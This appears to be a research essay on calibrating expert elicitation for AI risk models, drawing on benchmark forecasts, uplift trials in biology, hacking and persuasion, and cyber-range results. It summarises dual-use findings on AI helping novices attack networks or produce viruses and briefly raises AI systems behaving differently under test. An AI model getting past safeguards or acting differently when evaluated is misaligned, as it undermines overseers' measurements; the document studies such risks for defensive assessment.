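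The direction of experts' errors also matters because errors compound when estimates are multiplied. If an attack has eight steps and an expert overestimates the success probability of each by a tenth, the product is too high by a factor of 1.1⁸, or about 2.1. If the errors are instead independent, with a typical size of a tenth in either direction, many of them cancel and the product is typically off by less than a third. Narrow questions about each step therefore work well when an expert's errors vary in direction, but badly when the expert always errs the same way. A single direct question about the whole attack avoids this compounding but also loses the benefit of cancellation.

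A record of answers to seed questions would show which kind of expert the modeller has, and could also help settle the broader dispute. A security company might know how often its penetration testers had gained administrator rights at client companies. A modeller could ask some experts for that overall rate and others for the rate at each step, and see which group's figure came closer to the actual rate.

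The reader on LessWrong also pointed out that the parameters depend on each other. Once criminals notice that an attack has become profitable, more of them will try it. If an AI system doubles the success probability and the higher success rate then doubles the number of attempts, the damage rises fourfold, but a model that includes only the first effect predicts a doubling. The modeller replied that such links could be represented with copulas, which are functions that tie variables together without changing the distribution of each one. But every link adds a parameter for experts to estimate, and SaferAI was not convinced that the gain would be worth it.

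Jackson and colleagues note that the number of possible links between parameters grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. Getting a number for every pair in the ransomware scenario would add 45 questions to the 50 that each expert already answers. They think modellers can rarely justify assuming independence, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But they also see this as a reason to keep models small. A detailed model can look more precise than it is, and many participants in their workshop doubted that more detail makes sense when the data are so thin.

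### Validation without outcomes

Modelers can check a flood risk model against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and that there are few good records of near misses. Showing that such a model is accurate requires comparing it with outcomes, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. The workshop participants did not solve this problem, but they discussed what each kind of evidence could contribute.

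Benchmarks show what an AI system can do, but not how likely anyone is to use that ability or how much harm would follow. Historical records describe real harm, but the people who report incidents choose what to disclose, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. AI's role is often unclear. Databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, usually do not record whether AI helped with an attack, even when another source has confirmed that it did. Expert judgement fills the gaps, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts need data from the other sources to form any view. They say that risk models rely heavily on experts partly to make up for evaluations that do not measure what the models need.

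The baseline is also becoming harder to observe. As more criminals routinely use AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with. Jackson and colleagues expect that uplift may eventually be measurable only in trials with recruited participants. Seed questions based on records from before criminals widely used AI will remain useful for testing estimates of the baseline, but they will become less useful for identifying who can estimate the effect of a new system.

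The participants suggested some checks that don't require observed outcomes. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one parameter at a time and sees how much the result moves. If doubling a parameter barely changes the result, an error in it hardly matters. Modellers can use this to decide which parameters are worth testing the experts on, though not to confirm that any parameter is right. Modellers can also check whether the ranking of the most important parameters stays the same when different experts supply the numbers.

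Parts of a model may be testable even if the whole is not. Jackson and colleagues suggest designing trials of particular steps in a scenario and comparing the results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model. The order matters because once the modeller has used a result to set a parameter, that result can no longer test the parameter. It also can't test the experts if they saw it before they answered.

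Some uses of a risk model require less accuracy than others. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage and still agree on which of three defences would prevent the most harm. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as encouraging, and it may be enough for choosing between the defences, but it is not enough for applying a rule based on a fixed limit. If a developer had promised not to release a system that raised the success probability in the malware scenario above 50%, it would have had to withhold the system under panel A's estimate for the hardest exercise but could have released it under panel B's.

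Jackson and colleagues also favour using several risk models side by side, arguing that we can be more confident in results when models with different assumptions reach similar ones. This holds only to the extent that the models are independent. If they all use estimates from the same few experts, they will share those experts' mistakes. Only nine of 43 specialists were willing to take part in one study, so different teams could easily end up asking the same people.

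They cite weather forecasting as a precedent, where Bayesian model averaging combines several models and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. This is performance weighting applied to models instead of people. It works for the weather because forecasters find out the next day what happened and can update the weights. AI risk modellers have no comparable record for their models or their experts. The workshop paper's research priorities for elicitation are the use of superforecasters and the validity of simulated experts. The list does not include testing the human specialists, whose estimates modellers still use to check the simulated ones.

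## Forecasts of AI capability as seed questions

Modellers could test human experts by asking them to predict benchmark scores, as Lorenz and Fritz did with simulated experts. Developers release new AI systems every few months and report scores on many benchmarks, so modellers could turn almost any pairing of a benchmark and a future date into a seed question. The answers are numbers, so experts can give quantiles for them. They also become available within months and are public, so anyone can check the scoring.

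Task horizons have the same advantages. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, records how long tasks take a skilled person and works out each system's horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon can grow from minutes to days, which leaves experts more room to differ than a benchmark score that cannot go above 100%. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast near-term progress on this measure.

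### A question with a resolution rule

Here is how a modeller might write one such question for the ransomware study. The benchmark and all the numbers are invented.

> A testing institute holds 60 unpublished hacking exercises. The best AI system so far has solved 29 of them, or 48%. What percentage will the best system released to the public between 1 January and 31 March 2027 solve? Please give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

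> *Resolution:* The institute gives every system one attempt per exercise, with the same tools, the same computing budget and no human help. It publishes the scores by 30 April. If an exercise turns out to be faulty, the institute removes it from every system's score. If the institute removes more than six exercises, the modeller drops the question.

The incident responder answers 35%, 55% and 80%. The malware analyst answers 68%, 72% and 76%. In April the institute reports that the best system solved 39 exercises, or 65%. That result is between the responder's median and her 95% quantile, and below the analyst's 5% quantile, so it counts in a different interval for each of them. The analyst's information score on the question is 1.97 and the responder's is 0.46. After nine more questions, the modeller can calculate their weights.

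An expert who works for a developer may already have seen the scores of one of its unreleased systems, which is a reason to use exercises that no developer has.

### What a standing panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute already collects forecasts of this kind through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Seed questions could therefore test large differences between experts.

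The clearest comparison of a forecast with an outcome so far comes from LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

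But the 33% refers to problems from the third quarter of 2025. The website keeps changing its problems, and the Institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower, although its question will still resolve at 33% or more. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems. If so, GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two. The reader also points out that the four best earlier systems had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total.

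A system that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Because the question is about the best score, each additional system adds another chance of a lucky result. A single result on 15 problems is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI is improving. The forecasters are still partly at fault, since they could have allowed for luck when they answered.

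The 14% is also the panel's median, whereas the classical model needs each person's range. If an expert had answered 14% but put the 95% quantile at 40%, the outcome would have fallen inside that expert's range. LEAP collects more than a best guess for at least some quantities. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more.

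A modeller could score such answers with the same test as before. Quartiles divide the possible answers into four equally likely intervals, so the expected shares become

p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

Suppose an expert keeps underestimating progress. Of ten true answers, none falls below the expert's lower quartile, one falls between the lower quartile and the median, three fall between the median and the upper quartile, and six fall above the upper quartile. The expert's statistical accuracy would be about 0.02, low enough to reveal the problem. But quartiles don't test the extremes of an expert's distribution, and the damage estimates in the ransomware study depend heavily on those extremes.

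### When the answer depends on the test

A question about a benchmark can lose its clear answer if the set of problems changes or if the organisation that runs the test corrects its results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. If METR first published a horizon of 15 hours and then corrected it to 12, an expert's 90% range of 9 to 14 hours would miss the first figure but contain the second.

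Tests also run out of difficult tasks. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the published result is "at least 16 hours" and an expert's median forecast was 20 hours, nobody can tell whether the true value is above or below the forecast. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that scores on some benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that the benchmarks contain errors. An expert who correctly expects AI to keep improving would then overestimate the score.

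An AI system's score on a fixed set of correct problems still depends on how the test is run. The same study of biology benchmarks ran each system ten times on each benchmark. Prompting the systems to reason step by step made little difference, but the extended reasoning features built into some of them usually raised the score. The score can also depend on how many attempts a system gets, which tools it can use and whether it sees a list of possible answers. If a system scores 57% with one set-up and 71% with another, an expert who gave a range of 50% to 65% is right under the first and wrong under the second. A modeller who picks the set-up after seeing the experts' answers may therefore also be picking which experts get more weight.

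Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe complained that organisations report test results in different formats, which makes it hard to compare AI systems. They also worried that developers might tune systems to do well on particular benchmarks, and that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. A resolution rule can fix the number of attempts, the tools and the version of the benchmark, so a seed question about the score has a definite answer even if the score doesn't reflect what the system would do elsewhere.

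### The virology forecast

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the same people forecast a test score and estimated how that score would affect biological risk. The study drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only biosecurity and 17% only laboratory work. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 hypothetical results for language models.

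One of those results was that an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

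The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year and raised it to 1.5% if AI matched the best team. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then measured the human teams' performance and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best one by April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, AI had probably also reached another of the 13 results, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

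The forecasters had to predict the human teams' score as well as the AI's, because the Institute measured the teams only after the survey. Someone could have predicted o3's score exactly and still got the date wrong by overestimating the virologists. The human baseline was also higher than in the more widely quoted comparison, in which o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of individual virologists on questions from their specialities. SecureBio says AI began to outperform human virologists in February 2024, but this appears to refer to individuals rather than the best team.

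A bad capability forecast can make an overall risk estimate far too low even when the conditional estimate is right. An expert whose answers equal the medians would put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matches the best team. The overall risk is an average over the cases in which AI does and does not match the team, weighted by their probabilities. Even if the risk in the second case were zero, the expert can have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the team in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% is 0.3%. Once o3 matches the team, the expert's own answers imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the original figure.

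The conditional estimate may change too. A person who expected no AI system to match the best virologists before 2030 may have imagined a much more capable system than o3. After learning that o3 had matched them, that person could reasonably decide that the test is easier than it looked and that passing it means less. Another person could keep the estimate of 1.5%. Their accuracy about the date doesn't show which of them is right about the chance of an epidemic.

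The Institute's summary reports the date forecasts and the risk estimates separately. It does not compare the risk estimates of people who expected AI to match the team early with those of people who expected it late, so it does not establish whether accuracy went with higher estimates, with lower ones or with neither. (In another study, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes, superforecasters predicted the result of a laboratory trial more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.)

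The participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates are more useful for deciding what to do than the date forecast, but the virology result doesn't test them either.

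### Accuracy and long-run risk

The best evidence on whether accurate forecasters see more or less danger comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the risk to humanity by 2100. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examines the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

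Specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, an improvement several times the gap between the groups. This suggests that combining forecasts matters more than choosing between specialists and superforecasters as groups, though it offers little guidance on how to weight individuals.

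On AI the specialists were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
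| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the superforecasters' 2.3% were one person's answer about the date of the gold medal, the true date would fall before that person's 5% quantile and count as a miss. With the specialists' 8.6%, the date would fall just inside the 90% range. The classical model would therefore put the two answers in different intervals, although both groups thought the result unlikely.

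On the climate technology questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only on AI. The two fields' specialists were presumably mostly different people, but some of the specialists' success on AI may have come from a general expectation of rapid progress in their own subject.

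Forecasters underestimated AI progress in LEAP, the virology study and the tournament. If every seed question comes from a period like this, the experts who expected the fastest progress will get the highest weights, whether or not their reasons were good. The errors also tend to occur together, so each further question adds less information. A modeller could include questions about things that have changed slowly, such as how long companies take to fix known software flaws. An expert who expects everything to speed up would be less accurate on those.

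Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. A modeller can make the same comparison on a panel by treating the trend line as another expert, with a range based on how far off similar extrapolations have been in the past. If hardly any experts beat it, a good score may show only that an expert can extend a trend, which is little help in estimating how a ransomware crew will use a new tool.

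The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 participants, a correlation stronger than about 0.15 in either direction would normally be significant, so a strong relation is unlikely, but a weak one could have gone undetected. Errors in measuring accuracy from 38 questions would also have made any real relation look weaker.

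Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists gave higher estimates of long-run risk than superforecasters did, especially for AI, and that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The specialists did better on the AI questions, but this is limited reason to trust them more on AI risk, because the table covers only four AI outcomes. The correlations also don't support the idea that more accurate individuals are more worried. They don't refute it either if, as seems likely, the accuracy score pooled questions on all subjects, because pooling could hide skill on AI questions.

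A correlation of zero suggests that giving more weight to accurate forecasters would not consistently raise or lower the tournament's risk estimates. It doesn't show that the weights would be useless, because accurate forecasters might still be closer to the truth about long-run risk, though they might also be no better than anyone else. Nobody will know until much later, and the next group of tournament questions doesn't resolve until 2030.

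### From a score to an attack

SaferAI's malware workshop shows that experts can forecast scores well and still misjudge what those scores mean for real malware. The two panels' success probabilities differed by 34 percentage points because the panels disagreed about how the hardest exercise relates to real malware. If everyone had also predicted, correctly and with equally wide ranges, when an AI system would first solve that exercise, they would all have earned the same weight. The gap would have remained, because forecasting the score doesn't test how well experts judge its relation to real malware.

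SaferAI's target questions don't require a forecast of the score, because SaferAI tells the expert to assume that the AI system has the ability. To estimate the uplift, the expert has to work out what a crew of a certain skill would do with such a system and whether the victim's defences would stop the crew. In Hanea and Nane's classification, a benchmark forecast is a question about a future value in an adjacent subject. That puts it in the middle of their ranking, but the two subjects are far apart here.

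The weights could even favour the wrong people. An AI researcher who follows every new release might score very well despite having no experience with company networks. An incident responder with years of ransomware cases might underestimate AI progress on every question and receive almost no weight. Yet her experience is what the modeller needs for parameters that describe attacks without AI, and skill at predicting benchmarks is almost irrelevant to them. A modeller who uses benchmark forecasts at all should probably apply the resulting weights only to the uplift parameters.

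The strongest argument for these questions is that they can expose overconfident experts, such as the malware analyst. But an expert's misses on benchmark questions may all come from one mistaken belief about the pace of AI, which need not affect their judgement of network defences. A low score is a stronger sign of overconfidence if some of the true answers fell above the expert's ranges and others fell below.

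A modeller can also choose questions that require more of the same reasoning as the targets. For example, the modeller could tell the experts how an existing AI system did on Cybench and ask how many steps of an attack it completed on a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks), rather than asking when a score will rise. If the result already exists but is unpublished, the modeller could score the answers the same day. Panel A would presumably expect the skills from isolated exercises to carry over, while panel B would expect the system to struggle to link many steps, so the result would count against one of these views.

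Jackson and colleagues welcome the move towards open-ended tests like the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute, and their workshop participants broadly agreed that benchmarks should fit particular risk scenarios. But even an open-ended test leaves out the criminals if it only measures what an AI system does on its own. The bioterrorism model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes account of how AI helps people. Its estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6% only if AI both enables more students to make a complex virus and produces significant results in a separate study of how an attack would work in practice. An expert's record of forecasting benchmark scores would be little help in judging whether that sixfold increase is right.

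## Measured uplift, attack outcomes and losses as seed questions

An expert can forecast a benchmark score without considering how people will use the AI system. Three other sources provide figures closer to those in a risk model. Researchers run trials in which some people work with AI and others without it. Institutes let AI agents attack simulated networks and count how often the agents succeed. Companies, insurers and governments publish yearly figures on real attacks and their costs.

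### A trial with programmers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, so the difference between the groups measures uplift, apart from random error. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 and asked outside experts to predict the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. The programmers listed the tasks, which took about two hours each, in advance. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

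Outside experts in economics expected AI to shorten the work by 39%, and those in machine learning expected 38%. The programmers expected 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Working speed matters in the ransomware model because its modellers used working hours to estimate that a ten-person crew can make at most about 150 attempts a year. The same hours would allow 246 attempts if AI shortened the work by 39%, and 126 if AI lengthened it by 19%. The slowdown may not apply to ransomware crews, however, because Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with their projects contributed to it, and maintaining familiar code is not a ransomware crew's main work.

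The programmers' forecasts for single tasks were much better. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, so the programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But they were wrong about whether AI would help. A modeller who tests experts only on how attacks go without AI could therefore give a high weight to someone who can't estimate uplift.

The classical model cannot use the outside experts' forecasts, because they gave single figures without ranges. Becker and colleagues paid each expert up to $50, or up to $100 for about a third of them, and paid less the larger the squared error. This rewards experts for reporting the average of what they think possible, but gives them no reason to report an honest range. The payment also never falls below zero, so a forecaster who is already far off loses nothing by being further off, which Becker and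 colleagues acknowledge makes the rule improper. Asking for quantiles as well would have been cheap. The maximum payment for all 88 experts was about $6,000, whereas the programmers' time, at $150 an hour, cost roughly $74,000.

Even with quantiles, the trial's main result provides only one seed question. It might not have distinguished much between the experts, since the two groups' forecasts were nearly the same and both were wrong by almost 60 percentage points.

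METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because more and more programmers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which AI helps most. One programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem.

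METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than these figures. An expert who gave quantiles of 15%, 30% and 45% for the new programmers would miss the published 4% but might be right about programmers in general. The modeller can drop a question when a trial goes wrong in this way, but only under a rule written before the experts answer. Refusals will probably become more common, since people who rely on AI at work have little reason to join a group that must do without it.

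### A laboratory trial with recorded forecasts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three core tasks, the study's main outcome, as did four of the 77 with AI.

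Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These are the median forecasts, with the ratio that each pair of medians implies:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
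| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. The order reverses for the ratio of the two rates, which measures uplift. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but they expected AI to make the smallest relative difference.

Too few people succeeded in the trial to show which group judged AI's effect best. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and all the forecasts in the table lie inside it. Hong and colleagues also combined evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks. This is almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply, but it is also very uncertain. The superforecasters' better record on this trial therefore comes mainly from judging correctly how rarely beginners succeed, which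 is useful for a baseline parameter but is weak evidence about who understands uplift.

Luck also affects the observed success rates. Even an expert who knew that the true rate was 10% would need a 90% range from about 5% to 16%, because the number of successes in a group of 77 varies by chance. An expert who thinks only about the true rate and forgets the size of the group will give ranges that are too narrow.

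The resolution rule also has to cover people who drop out. In the trial, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions. If these 25 count as failures, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Among those who attended regularly, the shares were 79.7% and 62.5%. An expert who gave a range of 60% to 75% for the AI group would be right by the first count but not the second.

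This study has nearly everything that performance weighting needs. The forecasters gave quantiles, and the Institute scored them on twelve questions with known answers. They also estimated the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, which is close to a target question. The Institute did not compute weights from the scores, but it did identify the 15 most accurate forecasters. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. That difference is small compared with the remaining disagreement. The middle half of all estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. For the 15 most accurate forecasters, it ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, still a factor of about 70.

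Those 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, a selection without virologists would occur only about 1.5% of the time. This doesn't establish that virologists are poor forecasters, because one shared belief about how much novices can do would be enough to lower all their rankings. Someone who overestimates novices on the first task will probably overestimate them on the others too. If the correlation between an expert's errors were 0.5, twelve questions would measure the expert's average error about as well as two independent ones.

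When the Institute told the forecasters the result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell, but the summary's statement that most forecasters revised downwards is a little too strong. The forecasters also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the experiment with newer AI systems. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The results of a repeat would turn these forecasts into answered seed questions.

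But such trials are slow and expensive. METR (2026) puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new leading AI systems while the experiment was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, and notes that adding another AI system to an existing trial costs little because most costs are fixed.

A trial on a computer is easier to run than a laboratory trial but can give a very different answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity questions. Using this result as a seed question would favour experts who expect AI to help novices a lot, whereas using the laboratory trial would favour experts who expect it to help little. The laboratory trial is the better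 match if the target question is whether someone could carry out the physical work.

Questions about trials may also offset a weakness of benchmark questions. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on benchmarks, but in both the programming trial and the laboratory trial they overestimated how much it would help people. An expert who always gives high estimates would do badly on a mixture of both kinds of question.

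### Trials of hacking and persuasion

A trial of hacking would be more relevant to the ransomware scenario than a trial of biology. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to complete three simulated attacks, half of them with AI chatbots. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated differences could be due to chance.

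RAND's summary mentions no forecasts, but a modeller could have collected forecasts of twelve completion rates, one for each combination of three attacks, two skill levels and two groups. However, eight of those rates were for the two harder attacks and were presumably all close to zero. An expert could have got all eight right just by believing that those attacks were too hard for everyone, so these questions would hardly have tested anyone's judgement of AI.

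The trial also became outdated quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents, which act on a computer themselves instead of only giving advice. With little human guidance, the agents solved each challenge in under an hour. The participants had been given eight hours. The comparison reflects the AI systems of April 2026, and RAND did not publish the trial until 28 May. An expert who predicted that almost nobody would complete the harder attacks with a chatbot would have been right about the trial but badly wrong about what AI made possible by the time it was published. A seed question about uplift should therefore specify whether the AI gives advice or does the work.

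The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once. SaferAI asked the experts in its malware workshop to assume that attackers could get past all safeguards. An expert might therefore predict RAND's result well by expecting the safeguards to hold, which is irrelevant to the workshop's question.

Persuasion trials are faster and more precise. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI systems try to change strangers' minds about British policies in text conversations, which typically took 14 minutes. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The confidence interval for that last gap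 runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points, which is narrow enough for a modeller to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

These experiments also yield seed questions about why AI persuades. AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. An expert who attributed the advantage to the quality of the arguments would probably not have predicted this. Another result is closer to what risk modellers mean by uplift, because it concerns people who had help from AI. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, the debaters gained only about one point, which could be due to chance.

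The ransomware modellers had no benchmark for steps that involve deceiving people, so even a rough match would help. But someone who moves a slider on a questionnaire risks nothing, unlike an employee who hands over a password. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. That is somewhat closer because the donors gave real money, although they had no reason to suspect fraud.

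### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges let researchers observe a whole attack without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute has one where a complete attack takes 32 steps. An AI agent completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and the figure in a later test was 6 of 10.

These rates have the same form as the success probabilities in a risk model. A range can also measure how often an agent completes a step after reaching it, which corresponds to the conditional probabilities in the ransomware model. When an attack has many steps, a small change in the success rate at each step greatly changes the rate for the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, an agent that completes the attack 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. Raising this to 98.4% would double the rate for the whole attack. An expert who overestimated the success rate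 at each step by about two percentage points would therefore estimate twice the true rate for the whole attack.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Someone with no prior opinion about the rate who sees 3 successes in 10 should be 90% confident that it is between about 14% and 56%. For 6 in 10, the range is 35% to 80%. Even if the agent had not improved, a gap at least this large, in either direction, could appear about one time in four. A modeller could make the question sharper by asking for the average number of steps completed, which also distinguishes an agent that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3.

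The largest omission from cyber ranges is usually the defender. Many ranges contain only vulnerable machines that do not react, whereas in the ransomware scenario somebody may notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected computers. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its attacks on such a range, and a real security team would have stopped half of the successful ones. The risk model should then use a success probability of 30%. Predicting the 60% correctly does not show that an expert can estimate how often defenders would stop an attack.

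Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests need active defenders because AI may be helping defenders too, and because agents may soon solve the passive ranges completely. They also warn that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. But passive tests cost very little to run, and the team's agents solved all of the RAND challenges for less than $20 in total.

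A range also leaves out the criminals, who have to decide whether an attack is worth the risk of prison, choose a victim and negotiate a ransom. The result shows what an agent can do when told to attack, so it best matches scenarios in which criminals leave most of the work to AI. A trial with people is a better match for scenarios in which they use AI as an adviser.

New AI systems provide new questions every few months, and the tests take little time. But the pace of improvement can be hard to anticipate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports two estimates by the AI Security Institute of how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks. In November 2025, the Institute estimated that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. These rates mean yearly growth by factors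 of 2.8 and 5.9. Counts of completed attempts make better seed questions than such trends, because an institute can revise its estimate of a trend as new systems arrive. For its February estimate, the Institute also assumed a limit on how much text an AI system could process during a task, and a seed question should state such a limit too.

### Real attacks and losses

Trials and ranges mostly test judgements about success probabilities. In the nine scenarios of Murray, Quarks and colleagues, no single factor accounts for most of the uplift. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack all contribute. The experts also disagreed most about these quantities. The simulated experts gave considerably lower uplift for them than the human experts did, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. Of the three sources, only a record of real attacks could show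 whose estimates are closer to the truth.

Real attacks also include what the ranges leave out. Jackson and colleagues describe how an attack can last days or weeks while attackers and defenders respond to each other, and how both sides change their methods from month to month. This is hard to model, but it affects every yearly total.

Published totals also depend on how many victims report. Suppose ransomware crews attack 1,000 companies in one year and 20% of the victims report it. The next year, a new law raises that share to 30%, while the number of attacks falls to 900. The published count rises from 200 to 270, an increase of 35%, even though attacks have fallen by 10%. An expert who understood the criminals but forgot about the law would get the count wrong. A seed question about the published count can therefore be resolved, but it partly tests knowledge of reporting rules.

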